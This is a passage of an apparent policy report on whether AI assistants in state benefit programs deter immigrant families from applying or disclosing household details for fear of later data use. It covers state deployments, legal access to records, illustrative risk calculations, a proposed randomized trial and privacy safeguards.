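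Maryland's own privacy terms also leave room for later uses of personal information. A notice from the Maryland Department of Human Services limits the use of personal information to the purpose for which the law authorizes the department to collect it, except when "the law requires or allows" another use. The word "allows" makes this exception far broader than court orders. The department signs agreements with companies that process data for it and keeps personal information only as long as the purpose or the law requires. The State of Maryland's *Privacy and Security Policy* also lets the state remove identifying details from residents' information and share the result with other state agencies for research or to improve services.

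The assistant is part of Maryland Benefits, a platform that several agencies share, including the human services department, the health department and the department that runs the prisons, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). Sharing computer infrastructure doesn't mean that prison staff can read SNAP files. But an applicant who learned of the arrangement might wonder whether they can, and she wouldn't find the answer in the announcements.

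An official quoted by Governing gave a stronger assurance about AI tools that Maryland is building with grant money, saying the state is creating them on its own platform, "not through a commercial company," and will not train the AI on customers' personal content. This leaves open what happens to conversations with a Claude assistant, which does involve a commercial company. One of Maryland's newer tools, DocumentAI, checks the quality and accuracy of documents that applicants upload, according to Nava PBC's *Nava Labs and Annie E. Casey Foundation partner to improve benefit access*. A pay stub or lease can reveal an employer or a relative's name even if the applicant types nothing.

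The remark could also reach a model if a Massachusetts caseworker pasted her notes into ChatGPT. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* describes the state's ChatGPT workspace as "walled-off" and says it "does not train public AI models." Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told CommonWealth Beacon that the contract prohibits using the state's data to train any AI models. The Shoestring also reports this prohibition. Snyder added that OpenAI must ensure the data "remains in Massachusetts," and that the state regularly checks whether the contract's protections work.

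He also said that managers can't see what their employees type. This protects employees from surveillance but makes it harder for a supervisor to notice when someone pastes in an applicant's whole file. Massachusetts was developing a separate workspace for health data covered by federal privacy law.

The state was less strict in a draft contract it published in February 2026 for the MassHealth program that finds other insurers. The draft did not forbid training AI on MassHealth data, and The Shoestring reports that it was written on the assumption that contractors would refine their models on that data. The contractor would have to return or destroy the data when the contract ended, but a model might still retain what it had learned from the data.

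The Shoestring's *Mass. resident data may train the next generation of AI* (2026) describes how Massachusetts has also planned a "data commons" where companies could train AI on artificial records modeled on those of real residents, with health care as a priority. The artificial records are supposed to preserve statistical patterns without identifying anyone, but the state had not set the test they must pass. When a potential bidder asked how to balance privacy against usefulness, the state answered that the system should be "configurable." The state later put the project under further review.

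### Who can demand the record

A company's promise not to train a model on the mother's words addresses the fear that the company will profit from them or that a chatbot will repeat them to a stranger, but it doesn't prevent the government from demanding the record.

ICE would usually find the state's file more useful than the model company's logs, because the file is organized by name and address. The company's customer is the state, so the company may have no account in the mother's name to search. ICE would have to ask for a particular conversation or for everything that mentioned a certain person, and the company might have deleted those records by then.

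The law also makes the company's copy harder to get. ICE can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge, but it must go to court if the recipient refuses. Investigators generally need a search warrant to get the contents of stored messages under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that applies less clearly to chatbots. OpenAI's published policy has been to require a warrant or its equivalent before handing over what a user typed. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and overstaying a visa is ordinarily a civil violation, so the mother's remark alone would not be enough.

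In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which Homeland Security investigators had obtained in a child exploitation case. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government requests they receive, but these counts are a poor guide to the risk for benefit applicants because they would not include a demand that ICE sends to a state agency.

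Private lawsuits can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered many ordinary users and some businesses that used the API, none of whom were parties to the case. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

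SNAP's confidentiality law generally limits disclosure to people who run or enforce SNAP and related programs, but it has exceptions. One is that federal rules have long required SNAP offices to tell immigration authorities about household members they determine to be in the country unlawfully. Under Department of Agriculture (USDA) guidance, that determination has meant a formal finding backed by immigration authorities, such as a final deportation order. A sister's remark on the phone doesn't meet that standard, although the mother is unlikely to know this.

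The federal government may get the record more easily through its bulk demand for the states' SNAP data. The demand covers data since 2020, including names, Social Security numbers, addresses and immigration statuses. Massachusetts is one of the 21 states fighting it in court. The Shoestring reports that on February 26, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred USDA, while the case continues, from penalizing states that refuse.

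USDA's list of the data it wanted doesn't include call notes. But the executive order behind the demand covers "data generated by" state programs that receive federal money, and an AI summary might fit that description. The Massachusetts attorney general's office declined to comment on the question. If USDA obtained the summaries, they would become federal records, and ICE could ask for them under the statute it used to get Medicaid data.

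The auditors who check samples of SNAP cases can see the file too, and they may read the notes to find out who lives in the home. A neighbor or reporter generally can't use public records laws to get a family's file, because those laws exempt confidential benefit records. The Shoestring requested records about the AI systems.

The text sent to the model is probably kept only briefly and has fairly strong legal protection, although for the DTA pilot nobody outside the project can confirm this. The summary could stay in the file for years, and how well the law protects it may depend on the result of a lawsuit.

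### Software that looks for payment errors

Citizens with no immigrant relatives have their own reason to worry about what else a state does with their application. Under the 2025 budget law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6 percent or higher will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, and several states have turned to AI to reduce theirs, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

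Michigan's tool reviews cases before the state approves them. An official told state senators that it helps staff check cases line by line, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In three months, it conducted 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives each possible error a risk score. The vendor reported that the software helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, and the state says the software has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

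An applicant arguably gives her information so that the state can check her application before paying her. Searching old records for fraud or training software on them looks more like downstream use. The applicant may not care about the distinction if the state writes to ask her to explain herself.

People in Michigan have reason to be nervous, because an earlier automated system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia, which has bought the same software as Nevada, say that caseworkers still make the decisions.

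This kind of software could cause trouble for the mother even though she has told the truth. SNAP generally counts people as one household if they buy and prepare food together, so a brother who buys and cooks his own food can sleep on her sofa without belonging on her application. But a program that compared the application with a summary of her call might flag him as a missing household member. The same could happen to a citizen with a roommate. None of the reports on these tools describes a state that feeds call summaries into them, but an applicant who heard about both the summaries and the software might still say as little as possible on the phone.

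### The case for the tools and the objections

Officials mainly argue that agencies have too much work for their staff. According to Anthropic, caseworkers and other employees in Maryland manually process more than 150,000 documents a month for aid programs, and faster checks could get food and health coverage to families sooner. DTA hopes its call tool will shorten calls and let caseworkers listen instead of taking notes. Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that a person will always review what the AI produces before the state makes it public.

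The union that represents DTA's call center workers, Local 509 of the Service Employees International Union, partly agrees. Its spokesperson told The Shoestring that DTA misses a huge number of calls every day because it lacks staff. The union reached an agreement that protects jobs and lets caseworkers choose whether to use the summary tool. It says its members are satisfied with the terms, but it would still rather the state hired more people. Callers who don't want the tool used have to rely on the opt-out.

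Another union, the National Association of Government Employees, complained that Massachusetts announced the ChatGPT contract before the state finished bargaining. In Maryland, Donna Edwards of the state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told senators that employers should disclose what data they collect on workers, why they collect it, how long they keep it and who can see it. Benefit applicants would want to know the same things about their phone calls.

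State representative Erika Uyterhoeven made the most direct link to immigration enforcement. Writing as electerika in *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you*, she pointed out that ICE also uses OpenAI's technology, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. She didn't claim that the state's tool would share data with ICE, but complained that nobody could check because the governor had not released the contract. The advocacy group Progressive Massachusetts also demanded the contract's release in *Tell Gov. Healey*.

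ICE's use of the same company's models doesn't give it access to Massachusetts' workspace, just as two customers of one bank can't see each other's accounts. The connection could still make an applicant think the risk is higher, and without the contract the state has a hard time proving her wrong. In October 2026, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reported that advocates still had concerns and that lawmakers were considering new bills on privacy and AI.

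In Michigan, the American Civil Liberties Union asked for records on the SNAP review tool in the summer of 2026, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The group was mainly worried that AI makes mistakes. It had learned of the tool only from an official's testimony, which is another sign of how little the public knows about these systems.

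### What the deployments have measured

None of these deployments has a published measure of how many people avoided an AI tool or withheld information because of it. Maryland counts users and interactions, while Michigan and Nevada count errors and dollars. Chen and colleagues measured caseworkers' accuracy, their satisfaction and whether the chatbot made their work less burdensome. Gosciak and colleagues used hypothetical clients, so their study couldn't show whether real clients withhold information.

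Propel comes closest, because it recorded how many people accepted help and compared their benefits with those of a control group. But it did not report why people declined or whether those who used the chat left anything out. The control group shows whether the help worked. To show whether the AI deterred anyone, Propel would also need a comparison with help from a person.

DTA could quickly count how many callers refuse the AI, since every caller hears about it and can opt out. It could then compare refusals by language or by whether the household includes a noncitizen. The Shoestring reports how many calls the system processed but not how many people opted out. Even a low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because callers who have waited a long time for a caseworker may accept the AI to avoid losing their place. They might also stay on the line but avoid mentioning a relative.

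## Predicted effects of AI assistants on take-up, disclosure and trust

No published study seems to measure whether an AI assistant keeps people who fear later data use out of a benefit program, so predictions have to be inferred from other evidence. The closest studies ask about intentions or imagined situations. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, had ten SNAP applicants try a prototype assistant and interviewed them, but nobody applied for benefits through it. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, asked people in Estonia whether they would use government chatbots in hypothetical scenarios.

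The argument from public charge is that people avoid benefits when they expect someone to use their information against them later, and that some do so even though the feared rule doesn't apply to them. A commercial AI assistant adds a company and a new record, so people have another later use to worry about. By this reasoning, some eligible people will stay away from an agency that has an assistant, or tell the agency less, including people who have nothing to fear from the company.

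### How well the argument holds up

Enrollment records suggest that people respond to how they expect their data to be used. Medicaid enrollment fell in counties with many noncitizens before the 2019 rule took effect, and Hispanic citizens used SNAP less as Secure Communities spread. Polls suggest the worry extends far beyond immigrants. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, surveyed about 1,000 adults in early 2026. According to StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing*, 44 percent agreed they would not sign up for benefits they qualified for if they were unsure how the government would use their data.

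Far fewer people probably act that way. Hardly anyone can be sure what a government will do with their data, yet 83 percent of eligible people were on SNAP in 2012, according to *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019). Route Fifty's report on the poll, *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026), also quotes a state official who had seen "a significant reduction in use" of the state's dual-language phone line. The official was describing behavior but gave no figures, and fear of arrest could also explain the drop.

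There is also good evidence, such as the drop in WIC enrollment, that people respond to rules that don't apply to them. Interviews suggest that this caution carries over to AI. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) describes students who feel that the authorities constantly scrutinize their immigration status and who keep their use of AI short-term to leave less of a digital trail. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) draws on interviews with navigators, who help patients with limited English get health care. The navigators described fear of being in "the system" even among immigrants whose only reason for concern was an undocumented friend or relative.

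The claim that an AI company adds to the fear is the weakest part of the argument. Applicants have to know that a company is involved, and the company has to worry them more than the agency already does. Many won't know. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half the people who used Wanda, a virtual assistant for WIC in New York, thought they were starting an application. They probably didn't wonder whose software it was. But not knowing what a chatbot is can also make people more afraid. One navigator in *Designing Beyond Language* said that clients assume the chatbot is a robot trying to steal their information, while another said the families he works with rarely have such concerns.

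Some people may trust a company more than the state. In June 2026, 52 percent of registered voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47 percent said big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, the figures were 35 and 58 percent. Yet Pew Research Center (2019) found that more Americans were concerned about how companies used their data (79 percent) than about how the government did (64 percent). So people can see the government as the bigger threat and still worry more about what companies do with their data. Neither poll measures whether people would rather tell a company or the government about a relative. The Fox News poll also leaves out noncitizens, who can't register to vote in federal elections, and a mother who fears ICE may well prefer to tell a private company.

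One of Jo and colleagues' ten participants provides the best evidence that AI itself adds to the fear. This person would probably not give the assistant a case number, and would call to ask whether it was safe, but regularly emailed caseworkers the same kind of information. The same person felt safer with a web address ending in .gov or .org, while another participant was more comfortable with a system sponsored by a university or food bank than with one run by the government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 71 percent of adults think increased use of AI will make their personal information less secure, but this is a general opinion, and many of these people presumably use AI anyway.

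### Take-up

In the threshold formula, an assistant lowers the cost of applying but may raise the perceived risk. If it cuts the mother's cost from $200 to $50, her threshold rises from 2.8 to 2.95 percent. She is no better off if the assistant also raises her perceived risk by 0.15 percentage points. This break-even increase equals the saving divided by the loss she fears, so it differs greatly from person to person.

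| Who is applying | Loss the person fears | Rise in perceived risk that cancels a $150 saving |
|---|---|---|
| The mother, who fears a refused green card | $100,000 | 0.15 percentage points |
| A green card holder who fears a false fraud accusation | $10,000 | 1.5 percentage points |
| A citizen who fears identity theft | $1,000 | 15 percentage points |

These amounts are invented, and nobody can estimate a risk to a tenth of a percentage point. But they show how the same assistant could attract a citizen and deter the mother, even if both think it adds the same small risk.

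The effect also depends on whether people can avoid the assistant. If the mother can still use a paper form or talk to a caseworker, an assistant she distrusts leaves her no worse off. Take-up should fall only if the agency cuts back these alternatives, or if the assistant makes her think that the company receives every application. Caseworkers' use of AI could also give her that impression.

An average could hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose 20 percent of eligible households fear later use of their data. If an assistant lowers take-up by 8 points among these households and raises it by 2 points among the rest, overall take-up does not change.

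| Households | Share of all eligible households | Take-up before | Take-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fearful | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Fearful | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 76% | 76% |

In a state with 100,000 eligible households, 1,600 would gain benefits and 1,600 would lose them. If take-up instead rose by 4 points among households that weren't fearful, total take-up would rise by 1.6 points. The agency could then call the assistant a success, even though the same 1,600 fearful households would have dropped out.

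Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would rather have AI or a public servant decide welfare claims, with the AI faster but often less accurate. On a 100-point scale, people who claimed benefits were about 6 points less willing to choose AI than people who didn't. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, by 6.4 points in the American sample and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn money for guessing correctly. Officials who judge an assistant by their own reactions could easily overestimate claimants' willingness too. The study was about AI that makes decisions, and it didn't ask about privacy.

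AI assistants will most likely raise take-up slightly overall, with little gain or a loss among mixed-status households. Take-up among these households is more likely to fall where the assistant becomes the main way to apply.

### Disclosure

An assistant seems more likely to change what people say than whether they apply, because people lose less by holding something back than by giving up the whole benefit. People will probably ask general questions freely and become cautious once the assistant needs to know who they are. In the Estonian study, privacy concerns were related to whether people intended to use a chatbot to obtain a service, but not to whether they intended to use one for information. The navigators in *Designing Beyond Language* similarly expected clients to describe their symptoms to an AI but to be less willing to log in and save the chat.

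For a family like the mother's, four kinds of information seem most at risk.

| Information | Why she might withhold it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Address | ICE could use it to find her or her brother | She misses a letter about an interview |
| Household members | Naming her brother creates a record of him | The state pays the wrong amount or suspects fraud |
| Immigration status | The form lets her leave hers blank, but the chat might save it | The assistant gives advice that doesn't fit her family |
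| Informal income | Cash work may break the terms of her visa | The state overpays her and later demands the money back |

Fear of later data use will probably most affect what people disclose about household members and immigration status, because these come up naturally when someone explains a complicated situation. An address is harder to withhold because the agency needs it to send mail. Some people will also worry that leaving a blank looks suspicious. In *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025), a British study of essential online services, one person wondered whether leaving a form unfilled would look like "trying to hide something."

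Suppose the mother can get more SNAP for her son by proving what she pays in rent, but her brother's name is on the lease. The assistant asks her to upload the lease, and she doesn't. If proof of rent would have reduced the income the state counts by $400 a month, and the state cuts the payment by 30 cents for each dollar it counts, she loses $120 a month, or $1,440 a year. If she considers her brother's deportation as bad as losing $100,000, withholding the lease is worth it to her only if she thinks uploading it would raise the chance of his deportation by more than 1.44 percentage points.

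A good caseworker might solve the problem by suggesting another kind of proof. A caseworker did this for one of Jo and colleagues' participants, who had no lease to prove his housing costs. An assistant could make the same suggestion, but the mother may not want to tell it why she can't use the lease.

If she held back her pay stubs instead, she could lose the whole benefit. Missing information is already a common reason for denial. In a trial by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research team, a large southern state denied 21.1 percent of online SNAP applicants in the comparison group because caseworkers didn't have enough information to decide. Most of these people had probably forgotten a document or missed an interview, but the agency's records would look much the same for someone who withheld information out of fear.

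### Trust

Distrust of one AI system can spread to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. People who learned of a mistake by one government algorithm expected mistakes from a different algorithm too. People generalized less from a human official's mistake, which the paper attributes to their seeing AI systems as much alike and human officials as individuals. It also concludes that algorithmic failures may make people less inclined to apply for public services.

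If this is right, Michigan's false fraud accusations could make someone in Maryland wary of a chatbot from an unrelated company. A data leak might have the same effect, but these experiments were about errors and bias. They also mainly measured how distrust spreads from one algorithm to another, rather than loss of trust in caseworkers.

Code for America, which helps states build chatbots, says it has seen people's distrust of a bad chatbot spread to the agency behind it, but gives no measurements. Dong and colleagues found that the British participants most opposed to an AI system also expected to lose the most trust in a government that used it. This link is strong but unsurprising, since participants answered both questions about the same imagined system.

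Trust could also rise. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, a description of AI working well increased trust in government. They warn of "failure by success," in which a government gains trust from faster service and expands its use of AI, then loses trust as people learn about the drawbacks. An assistant could therefore be popular for a year and then lose trust when a news story reports that ICE has obtained users' conversations with it, a decline that a survey in the first few months would miss.

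Distrust of an assistant would probably spread to other programs that use it. In Maryland, a mother who distrusts the planned assistant when she applies for SNAP would encounter it again when she renews her son's Medicaid. The drop in WIC enrollment suggests that people don't always separate programs the way the law does, so a promise that covers only Medicaid conversations might not reassure her.

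### The case that assistants will help

An assistant could do more for immigrant families than for most other people. Without one, the mother might have to ask a neighbor or her six-year-old son to interpret. With an assistant that speaks her language, she could ask about the application at any hour without revealing her finances to the neighbor.

According to Rutgers University, an audit by Salas, Rivera and Singh published in October 2025 found chatbots on only 11 of 56 state and territorial SNAP websites. Four of the 11 supported Spanish. The chatbots often misunderstood nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. Newer language models can do much better, so whether people get good help in other languages increasingly depends on what agencies choose to provide.

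Applicants may also fear less judgment from an assistant than from a caseworker. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which 27 percent of people who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled named stigma as a barrier. One participant in their own study liked that "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care." Another, who said that a caseworker had recorded a false income, expected AI to be neutral but still preferred to get information from caseworkers. The study's ten participants don't represent immigrant families well, because they were recruited through an online forum about SNAP and nine had a bachelor's or professional degree.

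Faster correction of errors could keep families enrolled. Propel points out that people who lose benefits over a missed report often reapply, which starts a new 30-day process. Submitting the report late may restore payments sooner, so an assistant that explains this could spare a family weeks without food aid.

The strongest argument is that an assistant could reduce the fear itself. It could tell the mother that her son's Medicaid doesn't count as hers and that she may leave her own Social Security number blank. If this lowered her estimate of the risk by one percentage point, her expected loss would fall by $1,000, far more than the $150 she saves in time and trouble. But she would have to believe the answer, and she might need to describe her household to get one that fits her case.

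AI already appears to lead people to ask more of governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources said AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Nine involved benefits and social protection. In Germany, the caseload of some social courts rose by 55 percent in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. In most of the 84 cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest themselves.

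Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused. The cases also mostly concern AI that people chose for themselves, so they don't show how people react when an agency provides it. Governments may respond to a surge by making applications harder. Requiring people to appear in person would give families who fear being found even more reason to stay away.

### What trials of application help found

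Randomized trials show that help with an application can greatly increase enrollment among people who have little to fear. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over who were on Medicaid and probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled in it. One group received a letter saying they probably qualified. A second received nearly the same letter with the phone number of a nonprofit whose staff would fill out and submit the application for them. A third received nothing.

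| Group | On SNAP nine months later | Approximate cost per additional enrollee |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 6% | Not applicable |
| Letter | 11% | $20 |
| Letter and help | 18% | $60 |

This effect is much larger than we would expect from the mother's example, where saving $150 barely changes the threshold. Everyone in the trial was already on Medicaid, so the state already had their details. For someone who sees almost no risk in applying, the decision depends on the cost and on what she expects to get. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo conclude that many people underestimated the benefits of applying.

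The help was also less likely to reach the people who needed it most. People who enrolled because of the letters had higher incomes, were healthier and were more likely to speak English as their main language than those who enrolled without a letter. About 70 percent of letter recipients never called, and they seemed needier than those who did. An assistant that people have to find and open could easily have the same problem.

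Better software alone has had less effect. In the Office of Evaluation Sciences trial, 33,574 SNAP applicants received text messages in late 2023, and half got a link to a simpler document upload page that required no login. The link reduced denials for missing information by 1.1 percentage points, but enrollment was 43.8 percent with it and 43.3 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think some applicants may have used the tool only to learn that they didn't qualify. An assistant that answers questions could do more than an upload page, but the large gains in Pennsylvania came from people on the phone, and nobody has shown that an AI assistant can achieve similar gains among applicants who fear how their data will be used later.

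### A trial that could settle the question

A state could test these predictions by mailing invitations to families whose citizen children are on Medicaid but not SNAP. It would have to assign families at random before they visit a website, because a trial that starts with visitors would miss everyone too frightened to visit. One group would be offered the existing form and phone line. A second could also use an assistant run by a named AI company. A third could use an assistant with the same design, built on an openly available model that runs on the state's own computers. Researchers would have to check that both assistants gave equally good answers, and the state would have to tell families truthfully in each letter who would store the record of the conversation.

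Enrollment after nine months among households with a noncitizen would separate the main explanations.

| Result among households with a noncitizen | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both assistants raise enrollment equally | The help outweighs the fear, and the company makes little difference |
| The state-run assistant raises enrollment more | The company adds to the fear |
| The company-run assistant raises enrollment more | Families fear the state more than the company |
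| Both assistants lower enrollment | Families distrust the assistant whoever runs it |

If a fifth of the families were fearful, a trial the size of the one in Pennsylvania would include 2,000 of them in each group of 10,000. That would be just enough to give researchers about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in enrollment from 15 to 12 percent among the fearful families. Detecting smaller effects would require more families.

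To measure disclosure, researchers would need a second random assignment among people who have already started an application. Otherwise, if large households avoided the assistant, the remaining applicants would list fewer relatives even if nobody hid anyone. After the second assignment, the groups should have the same average household size, so a lower reported average with one assistant would suggest that people were leaving relatives out. Researchers wouldn't need to find out who the missing relatives were. To measure trust, they could ask families about the agency a year later and check whether the children were still on Medicaid.

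A similar comparison is planned for AI assistants in general. The AEA RCT Registry, a public database of economics experiments, lists an online study in which about 2,500 American adults choose among private assistants and another 2,500 can also choose a public one. The choices are hypothetical, so the study can show which kind of provider people say they prefer, but not whether they would give it their address.

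Researchers would also have to decide how to identify the fearful households. The simplest way would be to search Medicaid files for parents who left their own Social Security number blank, but that is the kind of later use these parents fear. Using published census figures to compare neighborhoods with more and fewer noncitizens would be safer, but the trial would need many more families.

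## Which safeguards restore confidence

Officials in Massachusetts and Maryland have tried to reassure residents about AI tools by promising that nobody will train models on their personal data. A mother who fully believes this promise still doesn't know what else could happen if she tells a benefit agency's AI assistant that her brother sleeps on her sofa. Staff at the AI company could read the remark, thieves could steal it, or investigators could demand it from the company. The agency could also share it from its own files.

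| What could happen to the remark | Promise not to train | Company deletes its copy quickly | Agency runs the model itself | Law limits what the agency may share | Agency never collects it | Do the public charge and Medicaid cases bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains a model on it | Prevents it | Little effect | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents it | No |
| Company staff read it | No effect | Reduces the risk | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents it | No |
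| Thieves steal it | No effect | Reduces the risk | Depends on the agency's security | No effect | Prevents it | No |
| Investigators or litigants demand it from the company | No effect | Reduces the risk | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents it | No |
| The agency passes it on | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces the risk | Prevents it | Yes |

A promise not to train AI models on people's data addresses only that use. Most of the evidence about fear concerns what governments do with information about people who use benefits. For example, CMS gave ICE addresses from Medicaid records, which did not involve an AI model.

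The table leaves out notices and community messengers because they change what people believe about a risk without changing the risk. They can help a lot when people overestimate the danger. But an agency that improves only its notices could raise enrollment without reducing the risk to any family.

### Leaving information out

If an agency never records a fact, nobody can later steal it from the agency or force the agency to hand it over. Since 2000, federal guidance has told states not to require a Social Security number or immigration status from people who aren't applying for themselves. A chatbot can weaken this protection by inviting people to describe their situation. An agency could have the chatbot ask narrower questions, such as how many people buy and cook food together, and tell people before they start typing not to mention the immigration status of relatives who aren't applying.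 Software could also remove names and numbers before the text reaches the model, though it would be more likely to miss a sentence like "he stayed after his visa ran out."

The census experiments are the best evidence that a form's questions affect how much of it people complete, since Hispanic respondents skipped fewer of the later questions when the form had no citizenship question. Some immigrant families also told the Urban Institute that requests for a Social Security number or proof of status had discouraged them from applying, though families with other worries would probably stay away even without those requests.

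Agencies have to keep some requirements that frighten people. The California Health Care Foundation's *Message Testing to Combat Public Charge’s Chilling Effect in California* (2020) describes six focus groups in Los Angeles in December 2019, mostly with immigrants not covered by the public charge test. One man said his wife had given up on Medi-Cal and food stamps when a social worker began asking about income tax. An office has to check income, but it could offer to look at pay stubs instead of asking about taxes before an applicant leaves.

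### New York's identity cards

New York City's dispute over its municipal identity card, IDNYC, shows how deleting records can protect people and the limits of that protection. A 2014 city law let any resident over 14 apply, whatever their immigration status. Applicants proved who they were and where they lived with documents such as foreign passports, visas and leases. The city kept copies for two years and promised to keep them confidential as far as the law allowed.

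The law also gave the agency in charge until December 31, 2016, to decide whether it still needed the copies. If it decided that it didn't, or made no decision, the city had to destroy them. By then, more than a million people had applied, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election.

Two members of the State Assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, requested the documents under the state's public records law and sued to stop the city from destroying them. A judge temporarily blocked the destruction. At the hearings, the assembly members argued that criminals could use the card to open bank accounts and that investigators would need the records. The president of a police sergeants' union testified that the documents could help police find a suspect through old addresses or relatives, a use that undocumented applicants would fear.

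John Miller, the police department's head of intelligence, disagreed. The department had at first wanted to keep everything, but he testified that keeping the copies was now the greater security risk because hackers could break into any network. Minardo (2017) ruled for the city in *Matter of Castorina v de Blasio*. He reasoned that the public records law gives people a right to request records that exist but doesn't require an agency to keep them.

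Minardo was less convinced by the promise of confidentiality, writing that "the government cannot promise what it cannot provide." The city had already released application documents in response to some subpoenas, although it had rejected others. DNAinfo (2017) reported that the city stopped keeping applicants' documents from January 2017. Not keeping documents is safer than deleting them later, because a lawsuit can halt scheduled deletions.

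In *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin*, Bannon (2019) upheld the city's refusal to release the old copies. She found that the personal details in them could endanger applicants. Releasing the 886,491 documents with those details blacked out would have taken more than 66,000 hours and produced a stack of nearly blank pages about 700 feet tall. The workload argument would probably be weaker today, since AI can black out documents with far less work.

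Even if the city had destroyed all the supporting documents as planned, it would have kept each application and photograph. A benefit agency could similarly delete the transcript of a call but keep the summary. Neither ruling includes data on whether deletion led more immigrants to apply for the card, so the case provides good evidence about legal risk but almost none about whether deletion restores confidence.

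A rough calculation shows why the length of time matters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a later government obtains the mother's record, and a 25 percent chance of harm if it does.

| How long the record exists | Chance that a later government obtains it | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 years | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Deleting the file after three years would bring the mother under her 2.8 percent threshold, but deleting it after ten years would not. Federal rules generally require states to keep SNAP case records for at least three years, so a state has little freedom to delete the file sooner, though it has far more freedom to delete chat logs.

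### Keeping the company out

An agency can run an openly available model on computers it controls. The company that made the model then never receives the conversations, so its staff can't read them and nobody can demand them from the company. But the agency has to secure and maintain the system itself, and if it is understaffed, it may do this worse than a large company would. If a contractor runs the servers, the contractor could also receive a subpoena.

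Safeguards are weaker when more organizations hold the data. In September 2026, Fry and Johnson (2026) reported in *As California debated sharing data on drivers, Homeland Security subpoenaed 17 million* that the federal government had demanded truckers' records from a national nonprofit database. California lawmakers had voted to share driver's license information with that database. A state gains little by refusing to give ICE a record if another organization has a copy and less reason to resist.

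No one has tested whether applicants would trust an assistant more if the state ran it itself, and those who fear the government might trust it less.

Letting people talk to a caseworker instead also keeps their information from the company, provided the caseworker doesn't put the conversation into an AI tool. But caseworkers have to be easy enough to reach that people choose them over the chatbot. In an earlier example, the mother counted the risk of telling a chatbot about her brother as a $100 loss. If calling a caseworker takes extra time that she values at $40, she calls. If calling delays a $3,000-a-year benefit by a month, she loses $250, so she uses the chatbot and may not mention her brother.

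The Pennsylvania trial of help by phone does not show how many people would choose a person over an AI service because of privacy. An agency could find out by offering both with the same waiting time and counting how many people choose each.

### What the law can stop

The strongest legal protection is purpose limitation, a binding rule that an agency may use data only for the purpose it was collected for. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential except in situations Congress has listed. An employee who illegally discloses a return can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue for damages. Title 13, the census law, is stricter. It limits the Census Bureau to statistical uses of people's answers, and even a court can't order the bureau to hand over an individual's form.

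Benefit applicants have weaker protection than taxpayers. SNAP's confidentiality law has exceptions for immigration reporting, and Medicaid's confidentiality rules did not stop CMS from sending addresses to ICE. Congress could pass a law for benefit records modeled on section 6103, the tax confidentiality statute, ideally one that also covers contractors and AI companies.

Such a law would still leave gaps. Courts enforced the tax statute only after the IRS had shared addresses with ICE. *Courts Blocked ICE From Accessing Immigrants' Tax Records* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that ICE then signed a $10 million contract with ThunderCat Technology in June 2026 for data on the taxpayer numbers that many undocumented immigrants use. People also give these numbers to banks, utility companies and lenders, and section 6103 doesn't stop those businesses from selling the information they hold.

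The contract describes the data as a tool for fraud investigations. Lawyers suing the government worry that ICE is using the data to get around the courts. Guerrero cites an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, which found that almost 90 percent of agents in the relevant branch had moved to routine immigration enforcement. That finding doesn't prove that ICE has used the data to find anyone.

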